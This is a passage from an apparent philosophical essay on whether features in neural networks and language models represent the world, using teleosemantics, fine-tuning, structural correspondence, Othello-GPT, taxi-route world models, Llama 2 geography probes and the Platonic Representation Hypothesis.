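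A feature can also get its meaning from how the rest of the network uses it, even when its inputs suggest none. Smith compares such a feature to the counter in a program's loop, which has a definite function but needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

Smith also argues that explaining a model's understanding by pointing to its features can lead to an endless regress. If someone says a model understands the concept of Arabic because it has an "Arabic" feature, they still have to explain what understands the feature. If the answer is another feature, the same question arises again. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the idea that all knowledge takes the form of explicit representations. A chess player may consult a mental picture of the board, but choosing a move on it is more or less the same problem as choosing one on the real board. To avoid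 the regress, some part of the system must respond in the right way without relying on another representation.

If meaning is use, the "Arabic" feature can have a meaning without anything understanding it. Later layers respond to the feature, for example by raising the scores of Arabic words, and these responses are part of what makes it an "Arabic" feature. What activates the feature matters too. Smith points out that a feature that only detects Arabic letters would be quite different from one that is also sensitive to grammar.

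On this view, a list of a network's features isn't enough to tell us what the network represents, because the same direction could mean something else in a network with different later layers. Some knowledge may also belong to no single feature. For example, if a chess program prefers a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, researchers may find the preference in the program but no feature that represents the reasons.

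### A bridge or the word "bridge"

A feature in a language model eventually affects which token the model chooses. Suppose a feature raises the score of "bridge" after "The ferry passed under the". It might represent that a bridge is there, which makes "bridge" a suitable next word, or it might be an instruction to write "bridge". Philosophers distinguish states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, from states that are supposed to make the world fit them, such as intentions. Yetman's account covers only the belief-like kind. If there is no bridge, a feature that represents one as present is wrong, but an instruction to write "bridge" is not, because an instruction can fail only if the model doesn't carry it out.

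To tell whether a feature represents the presence of a bridge or is an instruction to write "bridge", a researcher needs a prompt where the two should have different effects. After "Can we walk across the river here? Answer yes or no:", a feature for the presence of a bridge should make "yes" more likely, while an instruction to write "bridge" should still make "bridge" more likely. In a French text, the feature for the presence of a bridge should make "pont" more likely. Some features do seem to prepare particular outputs, but an instruction to write a name would not explain why the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was turned up. The wider the range of suitable effects, the less plausible it is that a feature is just an instruction to write one word.

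But even a wide range of effects may not connect the feature to a real bridge. If a novel mentions a bridge that never existed, "yes" is still the right answer when someone asks whether the river in the novel can be crossed. The later processing would be the same whether the feature represented bridges in the world or bridges in whatever the text describes.

This uncertainty also arises outside text. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the capture of prey. Researchers still disagree about what its activity represents, even though the frog acts directly on the world.

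The picture-cleaning network seems easier. If later layers respond to the "horse" feature by drawing a mane, then when the feature activates on the dim cow, they draw a mane that suits a horse and not the cow. This effect favours *horse* over *horse or cow at night* as what the feature represents, so its activation on the cow is a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a hand closes on empty air because some internal state has the effect it would have if an object were there.

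That verdict assumes that the network is supposed to restore what was in the picture. If it isn't, drawing a mane on a cow isn't an error. The verdict also assumes that the fault lies in the feature and not in the layers that use it. Similarly, a person wearing prism glasses may reach to the wrong side because the rest of the brain misuses intact visual information. To decide whether the "horse" feature is wrong or the later layers misuse it, we need to know what each is supposed to do.

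## What training selected a feature to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. According to the *selected-effects theory*, the dominant explanation among philosophers of biology, this is because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts pumping blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. The sound didn't help. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, so we can say it malfunctions. The *selection-based account* of content, or teleosemantics, extends this idea to representation. On this account, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

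### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the founding works of teleosemantics in the mid-1980s. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* presents it as an alternative to the more popular accounts based on correlation, such as those of Dretske and Fodor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of teleosemantics usually want to explain mental content in physical terms, so they can't rely on someone to interpret a mental state.

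Millikan distinguishes a signal's *producer* from its *consumer*. The chapter *Teleosemantics* explains this with monkeys that have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes listeners run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. A call is true in the circumstances where the listeners' response helps them survive. A leopard call with no leopard nearby is false, because climbing a tree then achieves nothing.

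Later versions, including Nicholas Shea's from 2018, give information a larger role. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this family of views, a state must carry information about something, have the function of carrying that information, and guide the system because it carries it. Their example is the cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Evolution selected these cells because their activity depended on real edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, where people see a triangle that nobody has drawn, the cells misrepresent by becoming active as if an edge were there. Shea also holds that learning within a single lifetime can create functions, which matters for networks because they learn but don't reproduce.

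In a network, earlier layers produce a feature and later layers consume it. If the later layers respond to the "horse" feature by drawing a mane, then on Millikan's approach we work out what the feature represents by asking when drawing a mane helped during training. The approach also explains why the feature is about horses but horses aren't about the feature, even though each carries the same amount of information about the other. Training adjusted the feature to fit horses, not the reverse.

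### Working out the content of one feature

To apply the account, a researcher lists everything the feature correlates with. The feature's content is the correlate that explains why the weights that produce the feature lowered the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces.

Suppose that the picture-cleaning network trained on the earlier collection of 10,000 pictures. Suppose also that each activation on a horse lowered the loss by 0.5, because the network restored the mane correctly, and that each activation on anything else raised it by 0.3.

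| Pictures on which the feature is active | Number | Effect on the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 950 | −475 |
| Cows at night | 120 | +36 |
| Other pictures | 44 | +13 |

Training kept the feature because of its activations on horses and despite its activations on cows, which made the network worse. The feature's content is therefore "horse", and its activations on cows are errors, even though "horse or cow at night" has more mutual information with the feature. This account also avoids "horse in good light", the overly narrow content that Usher's condition selected. Well-lit horses account for 792 of the 950 activations on horses, and so for 396 of the 475 points of benefit. The other 79 points come from horses in poor light, which "horse" also covers.

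A feature can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose the alarm state of Usher's vulnerable animal occurs 100 times, and a predator is present on only 10 of them. If each escape gains 50 units and each needless flight loses 1, the net benefit is 500 − 90 = 410. The state represents predators because all of the benefit comes from the occasions when one is present.

### Where the procedure gives no single answer

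The procedure can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together when the feature was useful. If every horse in the training pictures had a mane and no other animal did, "horse" and "animal with a mane" explain the same 475 points. Similarly, the state that makes a frog strike at prey might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. Past strikes succeeded because the target was food, which favours "food" on a consumer-based view like Millikan's. But the frog could find food only by responding to small dark moving things. If the state represents those, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misrepresented it.

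The benefit may also be a matter of degree. Suppose instead that the later layers use the "horse" feature to restore legs as well as manes, so that an activation on a cow at night lowers the loss by 0.05. Cows then contribute 6 of the 481 points of benefit, or about 1%. The account doesn't determine whether 1% is enough to make cows part of the feature's content.

Like Dretske's account, this one leaves open which part of training counts. A feature might first help by detecting brown patches and later by detecting the shape of a horse. We could prioritize the most recent period, but we'd still have to decide how far back it extends.

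Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exact content misguided when the aim is a scientific theory that explains behaviour. That is reasonable for the frog, since all the candidate contents predict the same behaviour in its usual pond. It is less reassuring when a researcher wants to know how a feature will respond to unfamiliar inputs, for which the candidate contents predict different responses.

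### Gradient descent and natural selection

Natural selection acts on a population whose members differ. Some leave more offspring than others, and their traits become more common. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a neural network, usually adjusts one network without any rivals. Suppose a weight w affects the loss L only through a feature's activation a. One training step on one example changes the weight by

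Δw = −η (∂L/∂a)(∂a/∂w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising the activation would lower the loss at a rate of 0.5, then ∂L/∂a = −0.5. With ∂a/∂w = 2 and η = 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01, the activation on that example rises by about 0.02, and the loss falls by about 0.01. Over many examples, the feature comes to respond to the kinds of input where responding helped.

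The selection-based account needs a feature to exist because of its useful effects, and the equation describes such a process, though one could call it shaping rather than selection because no variant of the feature competed with another and lost. In one respect, the link between usefulness and existence is closer in training than in evolution. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so a useless trait can spread because its owners also have a useful one, whereas gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for each weight. Training can still leave behind features that never helped, because if ∂L/∂a was zero on every example, the feature's weights stay at their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them.

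Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that training more clearly involves something like learning than the relevant kind of selection. They add that developers also select among designs, as makers of other artefacts do. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language model training meets the selection condition. Even some critics of world-directed content accept that training selects features, but dispute what it selects them to do.

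### Swampman and the swamp network

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of a man. The copy, called Swampman, walks and talks like the original but has no evolutionary or personal history. So according to the selection-based account, nothing in his head represents anything, a conclusion many people find absurd.

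Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a similar case for language models. One model goes through normal training. Another never sees any data, but its random starting weights happen to match the trained model's exactly. The two models give the same outputs and respond identically to every intervention, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained one has content. They follow Shea, who holds that without a history of selection or learning the copy's states have no functions, so nothing determines which outcomes count as successes or failures. Shea adds that even a brief period of learning would begin to supply the missing functions, so Swampman would not lack content for long.

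They also argue that the swamp model's states lack any informational link to the world when they first appear. This point seems weaker, because once someone ran the model on ordinary text, its features would correlate with the same things as the trained model's features. The overall argument therefore has to rest on the states' lack of functions.

An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because people copy the file for what training made it able to do. The "Stark" latent that Heap and colleagues found in a random network is closer to the swamp case. No training selected the network to respond to "Stark", so on this account the latent has no content. That verdict is plausible because the network does nothing useful with the latent, but it is harder to accept for a perfect duplicate of a capable model that arose by chance. The account also implies that researchers can't determine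 what a feature represents from the weights alone.

### From text to the world

Even if training gives features functions, those functions might concern only text, which is the worry behind the *vector grounding problem*. In the version of their paper published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on text can overcome this problem if its states have suitable causal and informational links to the world, and if a history of selection has given those states the function of carrying that information.

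They think the links are easy to find because the world shapes what people write. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". A language model is connected to uranium through other people's writing, but so are most people, who can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

For the condition on selection, they distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from its *ultimate* functions, which are the broader tasks it performs by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They argue cautiously that next-token training alone can select for world-directed functions in some restricted domains, because representing the situations behind the text requires fewer learned associations than memorising the text. Suppose there are 10 situations, each with 1,000 possible descriptions. Any of 1,000 continuations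 can follow each description. Memorising every pair takes 10 million associations. A network that first identifies the situation needs only 10,000 associations from descriptions to situations and 10,000 from situations to continuations.

A network might represent a situation because doing so lowers the loss, but that situation may be only the one the text describes. For example, the training data might include 100 reports that a horse is in a field, 10 of them false. If the story continues the same way whether or not the report is true, a "horse" feature might lower the loss by 0.5 on each report, or 50 points in total. "The report mentions a horse" accounts for all 50 points, while "a horse is in the field" accounts for only 45. But if false reports usually led to corrections that the feature made harder to predict, its activations on those reports would raise the loss. The actual horse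 would then explain the benefit better, as it did when activations on cows at night raised the loss.

Next-token training can select for information about the world only where later text depends on the facts, not merely on what earlier text claimed. In a complete and accurate record of a board game, the text determines the position, so what it claims always matches the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence comes from models trained on such records. They accept that ordinary text is much messier.

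*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, is more pessimistic and concludes that the features of pretrained language models represent co-occurrence statistics. This seems right for word2vec, the first model to which *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk abstract from Umeå University, applies teleosemantics. Word2vec's loss depends only on how often words occur near one another, so it can't favour a vector for carrying any other information. A transformer predicts from whole passages and can benefit from representing much more. Its loss plausibly measures co-occurrence statistics, but it doesn't follow that every feature represents a statistic. Similarly, nobody concludes that the frog's state represents reproduction, even though it helped the frog's ancestors to reproduce.

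Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire temporary functions while it reads a prompt. In one experiment they cite, a prompt gave examples of colour words paired with numerical coordinates, and a model had to give the coordinates for a new word. They argue that the examples set up a task about the world and that the model's processing then favours activations that suit the task. This is a looser sense of selection, because the weights don't change and no activation persists as a result of its success. The model also receives the coordinates only as more text.

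### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their example, people compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. Training then makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It preserves internal states that help the model give true answers because those states carry information about the facts, so whether the states are correct depends on the world. The argument doesn't require the model to be perfectly accurate. If the model invents a court case, a state selected for accuracy has misrepresented the world by failing to perform its function.

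*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes instead that fine-tuning redirects features toward the beliefs people express in text and in their judgments of answers. The same procedure for finding content seems to support this. Suppose a model can assert any of 1,000 claims, and earns one point for each claim that raters believe and loses one for each that they reject. Of these, 600 are true and believed, 50 are false and believed, 30 are true and rejected, and 320 are false and rejected. A feature that leads the model to assert exactly the true claims earns 600 − 30 = 570 points. A feature that leads it to assert exactly the believed claims earns 600 + 50 = 650. Belief explains the reward better than truth does, because a claim that raters believe earns a point even if it is false.

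Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, goes further and argues that the model has no link of its own to the world. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026.) Selection made the frog's state useful for the frog's own survival in the world the state is about. A language model, by contrast, learns from text, takes its standard of accuracy from human raters, and succeeds by producing suitable language, so it is connected to the world only through the raters. Arai and Tsugawa similarly argue that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

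Other systems also get their standards from people. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's own summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune a PID controller, a simple device that can hold a temperature near a target, to guide successful behaviour. A borrowed standard can still concern things in the world. A sniffer dog learns to find explosives because a handler rewards it, although explosives do nothing for the dog. If it sits down beside a harmless suitcase, we'd say it was wrong about explosives. But the dog can smell explosives, and it learns about the handler's beliefs mostly from the rewards. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, since it receives a great deal of text in which people express their beliefs but has no direct contact with what those beliefs are about. The dog example is therefore a better reply to Cojocariu's complaint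 about borrowed standards than to the complaint about learning from text.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas a language model's states depend on text that people wrote earlier. If settlers took a language model to Mars, it would keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Their use of "outside" would soon change, but the model's wouldn't until it trained on new text. This shows that the model is out of date, not that it represents nothing. A frog that keeps striking at pellets in a laboratory is also responding in a way shaped by its old environment, which is an error according to teleosemantics. If content required constant contact, most people couldn't think about ancient cities either. Cojocariu could reply that people understand ancient cities through walls and streets they have encountered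 themselves.

Part of this criticism applies to animals too. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whose work Cojocariu draws on, hold that basic minds are directed at objects without representing them. Mann (2021) discusses an objection to teleosemantics based on their work. If Hutto and Myin are right, the frog does not represent the fly, and selection produces no content in frogs or networks.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models are sources of mental content. He finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content, when pretraining is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it has content, since simple animals can have states with content while a more complex system may have none.

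Their reply is fair, but fine-tuning may barely change the weights that produce a given feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the feature persists because it helps the model answer truthfully. But the fine-tuning method they use as an example, like many others, also constrains the model to stay close to its original behaviour, and a feature could persist for that reason alone. If no fine-tuning example involved medieval coins, a feature for them presumably keeps whatever content pretraining gave it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit of this kind and restrict their argument to domains where fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. Two neighbouring features in the same model could then have different kinds of content, one about the world and the other about text.

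Adding a camera or a robot body doesn't settle whether a model's features represent the world either. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but its training doesn't depend on whether the robot succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot gives the language model no new content. Some newer robot models do learn from images, bodily states and actions together. When training favours internal states because they help an action succeed, the reward can depend directly on the world, such as whether a cup is on a shelf, rather than on a rater's opinion.

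### One feature before and after fine-tuning

Suppose a feature is active on some city names and leads a model to call those cities capitals. Before fine-tuning, it is active on "Sydney" because many writers in the training text mistake Sydney for Australia's capital. Raters correct this error during fine-tuning. But another country has recently moved its capital, and none of the raters know, so the feature remains active on the old capital's name. The views imply different verdicts on these two activations.

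| View | On "Sydney", before fine-tuning | On the old capital, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Wrong only if text prediction selected the feature to carry information about capitals | Wrong, because training selected the feature for accuracy about capitals |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Correct if it fits the patterns in the text | Correct, because it matches what people believe |
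| Cojocariu | Not about the city itself; it follows the use of words | Still not about the city itself; the raters are the ones who are wrong about it |
| Grindrod | The feature has no mental content, but the sentence "Sydney is the capital" is meaningful and false | The same, for the sentence about the old capital |

Grindrod can call the sentences false because he thinks a model's words get their meaning from the public language it takes part in. On one theory he applies, a model can use a name that people have already established, but it can't help establish one.

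All four views fit the same activations and intervention results, so testing the finished model can't decide between them. The training record could help with part of the disagreement. A researcher with the data and saved versions of the model could measure whether the feature lowered the loss on false claims as much as on true ones, and whether raters' mistakes strengthened it. When a developer releases only the final weights, outsiders can't make these measurements.

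## Whether sets of features mirror the structure of the world

Each of these four views considers the capital-city feature by itself. But a network's features are also related to one another, and these relations might match relations in the world. A dot on a map stands for Lyon largely because of where it lies among the other dots, and perhaps features get their content in a similar way.

### Distances between vectors and distances between cities

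A *structural correspondence* is an assignment of internal items to outside things that preserves a pattern of relations. Suppose a network produces one vector when it reads "Paris", another for "Lyon" and a third for "Marseille". In a straight line, Paris is about 390 km from Lyon and 660 km from Marseille, and Lyon is about 280 km from Marseille. If the vectors for these pairs of names are 3.9, 6.6 and 2.8 units apart, then for any two of the cities a and b

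‖f(a) − f(b)‖ = d(a, b) / 100

where f(a) is the vector for a and d is the distance in kilometres. If we exchange the vectors for Lyon and Marseille, the equation fails. The relation inside the network is distance between activations, not distance on the ground, but only the pattern has to match. A weaker correspondence might preserve only the order of the distances, so that the vector for Lyon is nearer to the one for Marseille than to the one for Paris.

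In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can let a mug, a spoon and a lamp stand for Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and define the "separation" of any two of them as the distance between their cities. The three objects then match the map perfectly, although we have learned nothing about the objects themselves. We can do the same with any two sets of the same size, because we can always define relations on one set that match the relations on the other.

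One remedy is to allow only relations that the items already have, such as ordinary distance between vectors. This rules out the mug and the spoon, but not coincidental matches. Three suitably spaced trees in a garden would match the three vectors as well as the cities do.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a correspondence gives a system content only if the system exploits it. For this, later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the system's internal states. If neurons differed slightly in hue, their hues might line up with some series of things in the environment, but the brain could not exploit this because nothing in it responds to hue. The system's success must also depend on how closely the internal relation matches the relation between things in the world. Distances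 between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches a fly. Williams defines success by what training reinforced, as the selection-based account does.

There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between vectors. In an experiment Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted the vector that a model added when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to write "China" made it favour "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the model can't rely on this operation alone.

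Williams's condition also allows a structure to represent something inaccurately. The task determines that a map is about Lisbon, and the map can then fit Lisbon well or badly. If a structure represented whatever it matched best, a bad map of Lisbon would be a good map of some other city, perhaps an imaginary one. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reports the common objection that an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. He also notes that representation has a direction, which resemblance lacks, since Lisbon resembles its map as much as the map resembles Lisbon.

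### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games make good tests because researchers know their structure exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal can depend on discs several squares away.

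Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. It was given no information about the rules or about which squares are neighbours. The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. The researchers then trained another copy without the games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on full games was still 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

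Only nonlinear probes could read the board position from the network's activations. The best two-layer probe had an error rate of 1.7%, the figure Goldstein and Levinstein cite, while linear probes never got below 20%. On a network with random weights, both kinds had error rates of about 25% or more. The researchers also plotted the vector that the probe had learned for each square and joined the vectors of neighbouring squares. The plot looked somewhat like the board's grid, although the random network also produced a jumbled version of the grid.

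A nonlinear probe may itself compute the information it is meant to find in the network. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that recovers the list of moves from the activations, learns the rules of Othello during its own training, and uses both to compute the board. This probe would succeed even if the network did not represent the board.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors both illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them. The average number of errors per position was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is good evidence that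 the network uses the representation. It also shows what a misrepresentation would be, since after the edit the network's predictions fit the altered board instead of the one the game had produced.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them, so it can't compute the colour even if m and t can each be read perfectly from the activations.

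Linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% for linear probes on colour. The researchers could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

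*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the comparison to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

### How freely researchers may choose the mapping

Interventions also depend on a mapping between the network and what it supposedly represents. In the theory of *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if some function maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and preserves the effects of interventions. Changing the activations and then applying the function must give the same result as applying the function and then changing the corresponding variable. For Othello-GPT, the algorithm could be the rule for finding legal moves, and one of its variables could be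 the state of square E6.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the mapping can be any function, it can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The models can't do this task, but a flexible enough mapping matched them perfectly to an algorithm that can.

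This result is a formal counterpart of Newman's objection. If different inputs always produce different activations, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and translate any change in those variables back into activations. Goldstein and Levinstein's clever probe does the first half of this.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, and Othello-GPT passes this stricter test. The restriction is partly justified because each layer of a transformer begins by multiplying the activations by matrices, which makes linear information easy for it to use. But the restriction can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that encodes the squared distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. We could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation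 of squared distance. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linearity requirement, researchers have no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

### Local rules and inconsistent streets

Othello-GPT has a usable representation of the board, but it doesn't seem to work out the board by one general procedure. A person would start from the opening position and update the board after each move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this over a long game, because it would need roughly one layer per move.

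Researchers who traced the network's computations found many narrow rules instead. One neuron is active when a player has just taken A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to similar patterns elsewhere on the board. It is also wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the network then takes longer to reach the correct state. In total, 610 neurons each detected a group of disc patterns that make one particular move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in three of the layers covered about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal.

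Nanda and colleagues found that the network may not always need the whole board to identify legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, it often identified them in an earlier layer than the one where probes could first read every square correctly. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the network's representation of the board still affected its predictions in late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network probably uses both the board and some simpler rules.

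Features can correspond to the board even if the network computes them with narrow rules, just as a map can be accurate even if different surveyors drew its parts by different methods. But a network that learned a separate rule for each part of the board may fail in positions that were rare in training, which limits how far we should trust the correspondence.

Sometimes a network's predictions don't fit any single map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks were very good at choosing legal turns, and the researchers tested whether those choices were also consistent. In the *compression* test, they gave a network two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both,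 which is the criterion for two routes sharing a causal state. All the networks did poorly. In the *distinction* test, the two routes led to different states, and the network had to recognise continuations that were possible after only one of them. Networks trained on shortest paths also did poorly on this test, while one trained on random walks did well.

A probe for the current intersection could miss this inconsistency. It might identify the correct intersection after each route, even though the network then treats the two routes differently.

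The results depend partly on how researchers train the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a transformer that also learns to predict its own next internal state. It gave identical continuations for 71% of pairs of routes to the same place. This was the best result among the methods compared, but a network with a true map would score 100%. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several tokens at once improved compression (treating routes to the same place alike) but slightly worsened distinction (telling different places apart). Training that merges routes with similar futures can evidently also merge different places, though a further change to the training improved compression without worsening distinction.

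Vafa and colleagues report a similar problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well, then trained it further to predict the forces on them. This second task should have been easy if the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, but its predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, and the laws that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network's features may still have corresponded to the planets' positions, but they did not seem to correspond to the forces that explain those positions.

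### A map of the world in Llama 2

The best-known evidence of structural correspondence in language models trained on ordinary text concerns geography and history. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's open Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world. They trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They used the same method to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

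For the largest 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe's R² on names it had not seen was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for the United States, 0.36 for New York and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures. Nonlinear probes did little better, with an R² of 0.93 for places worldwide. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a nonlinear probe to measure how much information about location a model contains in any form. That is a reasonable aim, but a nonlinear probe gives weaker evidence than a linear one that the model itself arranges places as on a map.

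Even a linear probe can add geographic information that the model does not represent. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have only a separate feature for each country, such as "in France" and "in Japan". A probe could then give each feature the latitude of its country's centre, about 46° for France and 36° for Japan. It would put Marseille at 46° and Sapporo at 36°, although both are at about 43°. These predictions could still have a high R², because much of the variation in latitude is between countries, but the model would represent only which country each place is in.

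To test this, the researchers trained probes with one country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error averaged 0.07 when training included the country and 0.16 when it didn't. If the model had only country features, a probe trained without France couldn't locate French places, and the error would be higher than 0.16. The probes tended to get a missing country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, since it could instead have features for larger regions that cross national borders.

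For historical figures, leaving out a century hardly changed the error, which rose from 0.115 to 0.119. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not far from chance. The evidence for an ordered structure is therefore much stronger for centuries than for New York.

The structure might also come from the text rather than the world. Writers often mention nearby towns together, so the statistics of place names resemble a map. Similar statistics produced the circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found, and they could also produce a rough map. Williams points out that a model might use its correspondence with these statistics, while its correspondence with real distances is only a side effect.

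Interventions could help here. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes for city coordinates on two smaller models. As Williams reports, they then moved the activations for a city away from the values that fitted its true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Moving the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams thinks the models' success should depend on whether their answers are probable, not whether they are true, because the models were trained only to predict text. He also objects that the researchers didn't compare geography with the rival explanation, the statistics of place names.

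Williams suggests altering a model's activations to fit either the structure of the world or the patterns in text more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The test needs cases where the two differ. London is about 1,900 km from Reykjavik and 5,600 km from New York, but writers presumably mention it far more often with New York. If the model uses real distances, moving London's vector closer to Reykjavik's should improve its performance more than moving it closer to New York's. Which answers count as better would depend on the model's training.

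### Whether different networks converge on one structure

If networks with different designs and training data arrive at the same structure, that structure might come from the world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, named after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind appearances. Landau and Keren (2026) describe the evidence in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Researchers calculate how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether the same pairs are similar in another network. They can compare a language model with an image model by giving one captions and the other the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues found that the match between networks increased as models became larger and better, even between language and image models.

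*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even when the networks are no more similar. Deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

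Their correction estimates how high a score chance alone would produce. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which applies the same method, sets out the steps. Researchers shuffle the inputs so that, for example, captions no longer match their pictures, and again take the best score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and choose a threshold c that few of the shuffled scores exceed. Any real score S at or below c becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. A simple formula that does this is

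corrected score = (S − c) / (1 − c) for S above c

Suppose that two small networks score 0.20 with a threshold of 0.14, and two large ones score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25. Both corrected scores are about 0.07, so the apparent increase is due to chance.

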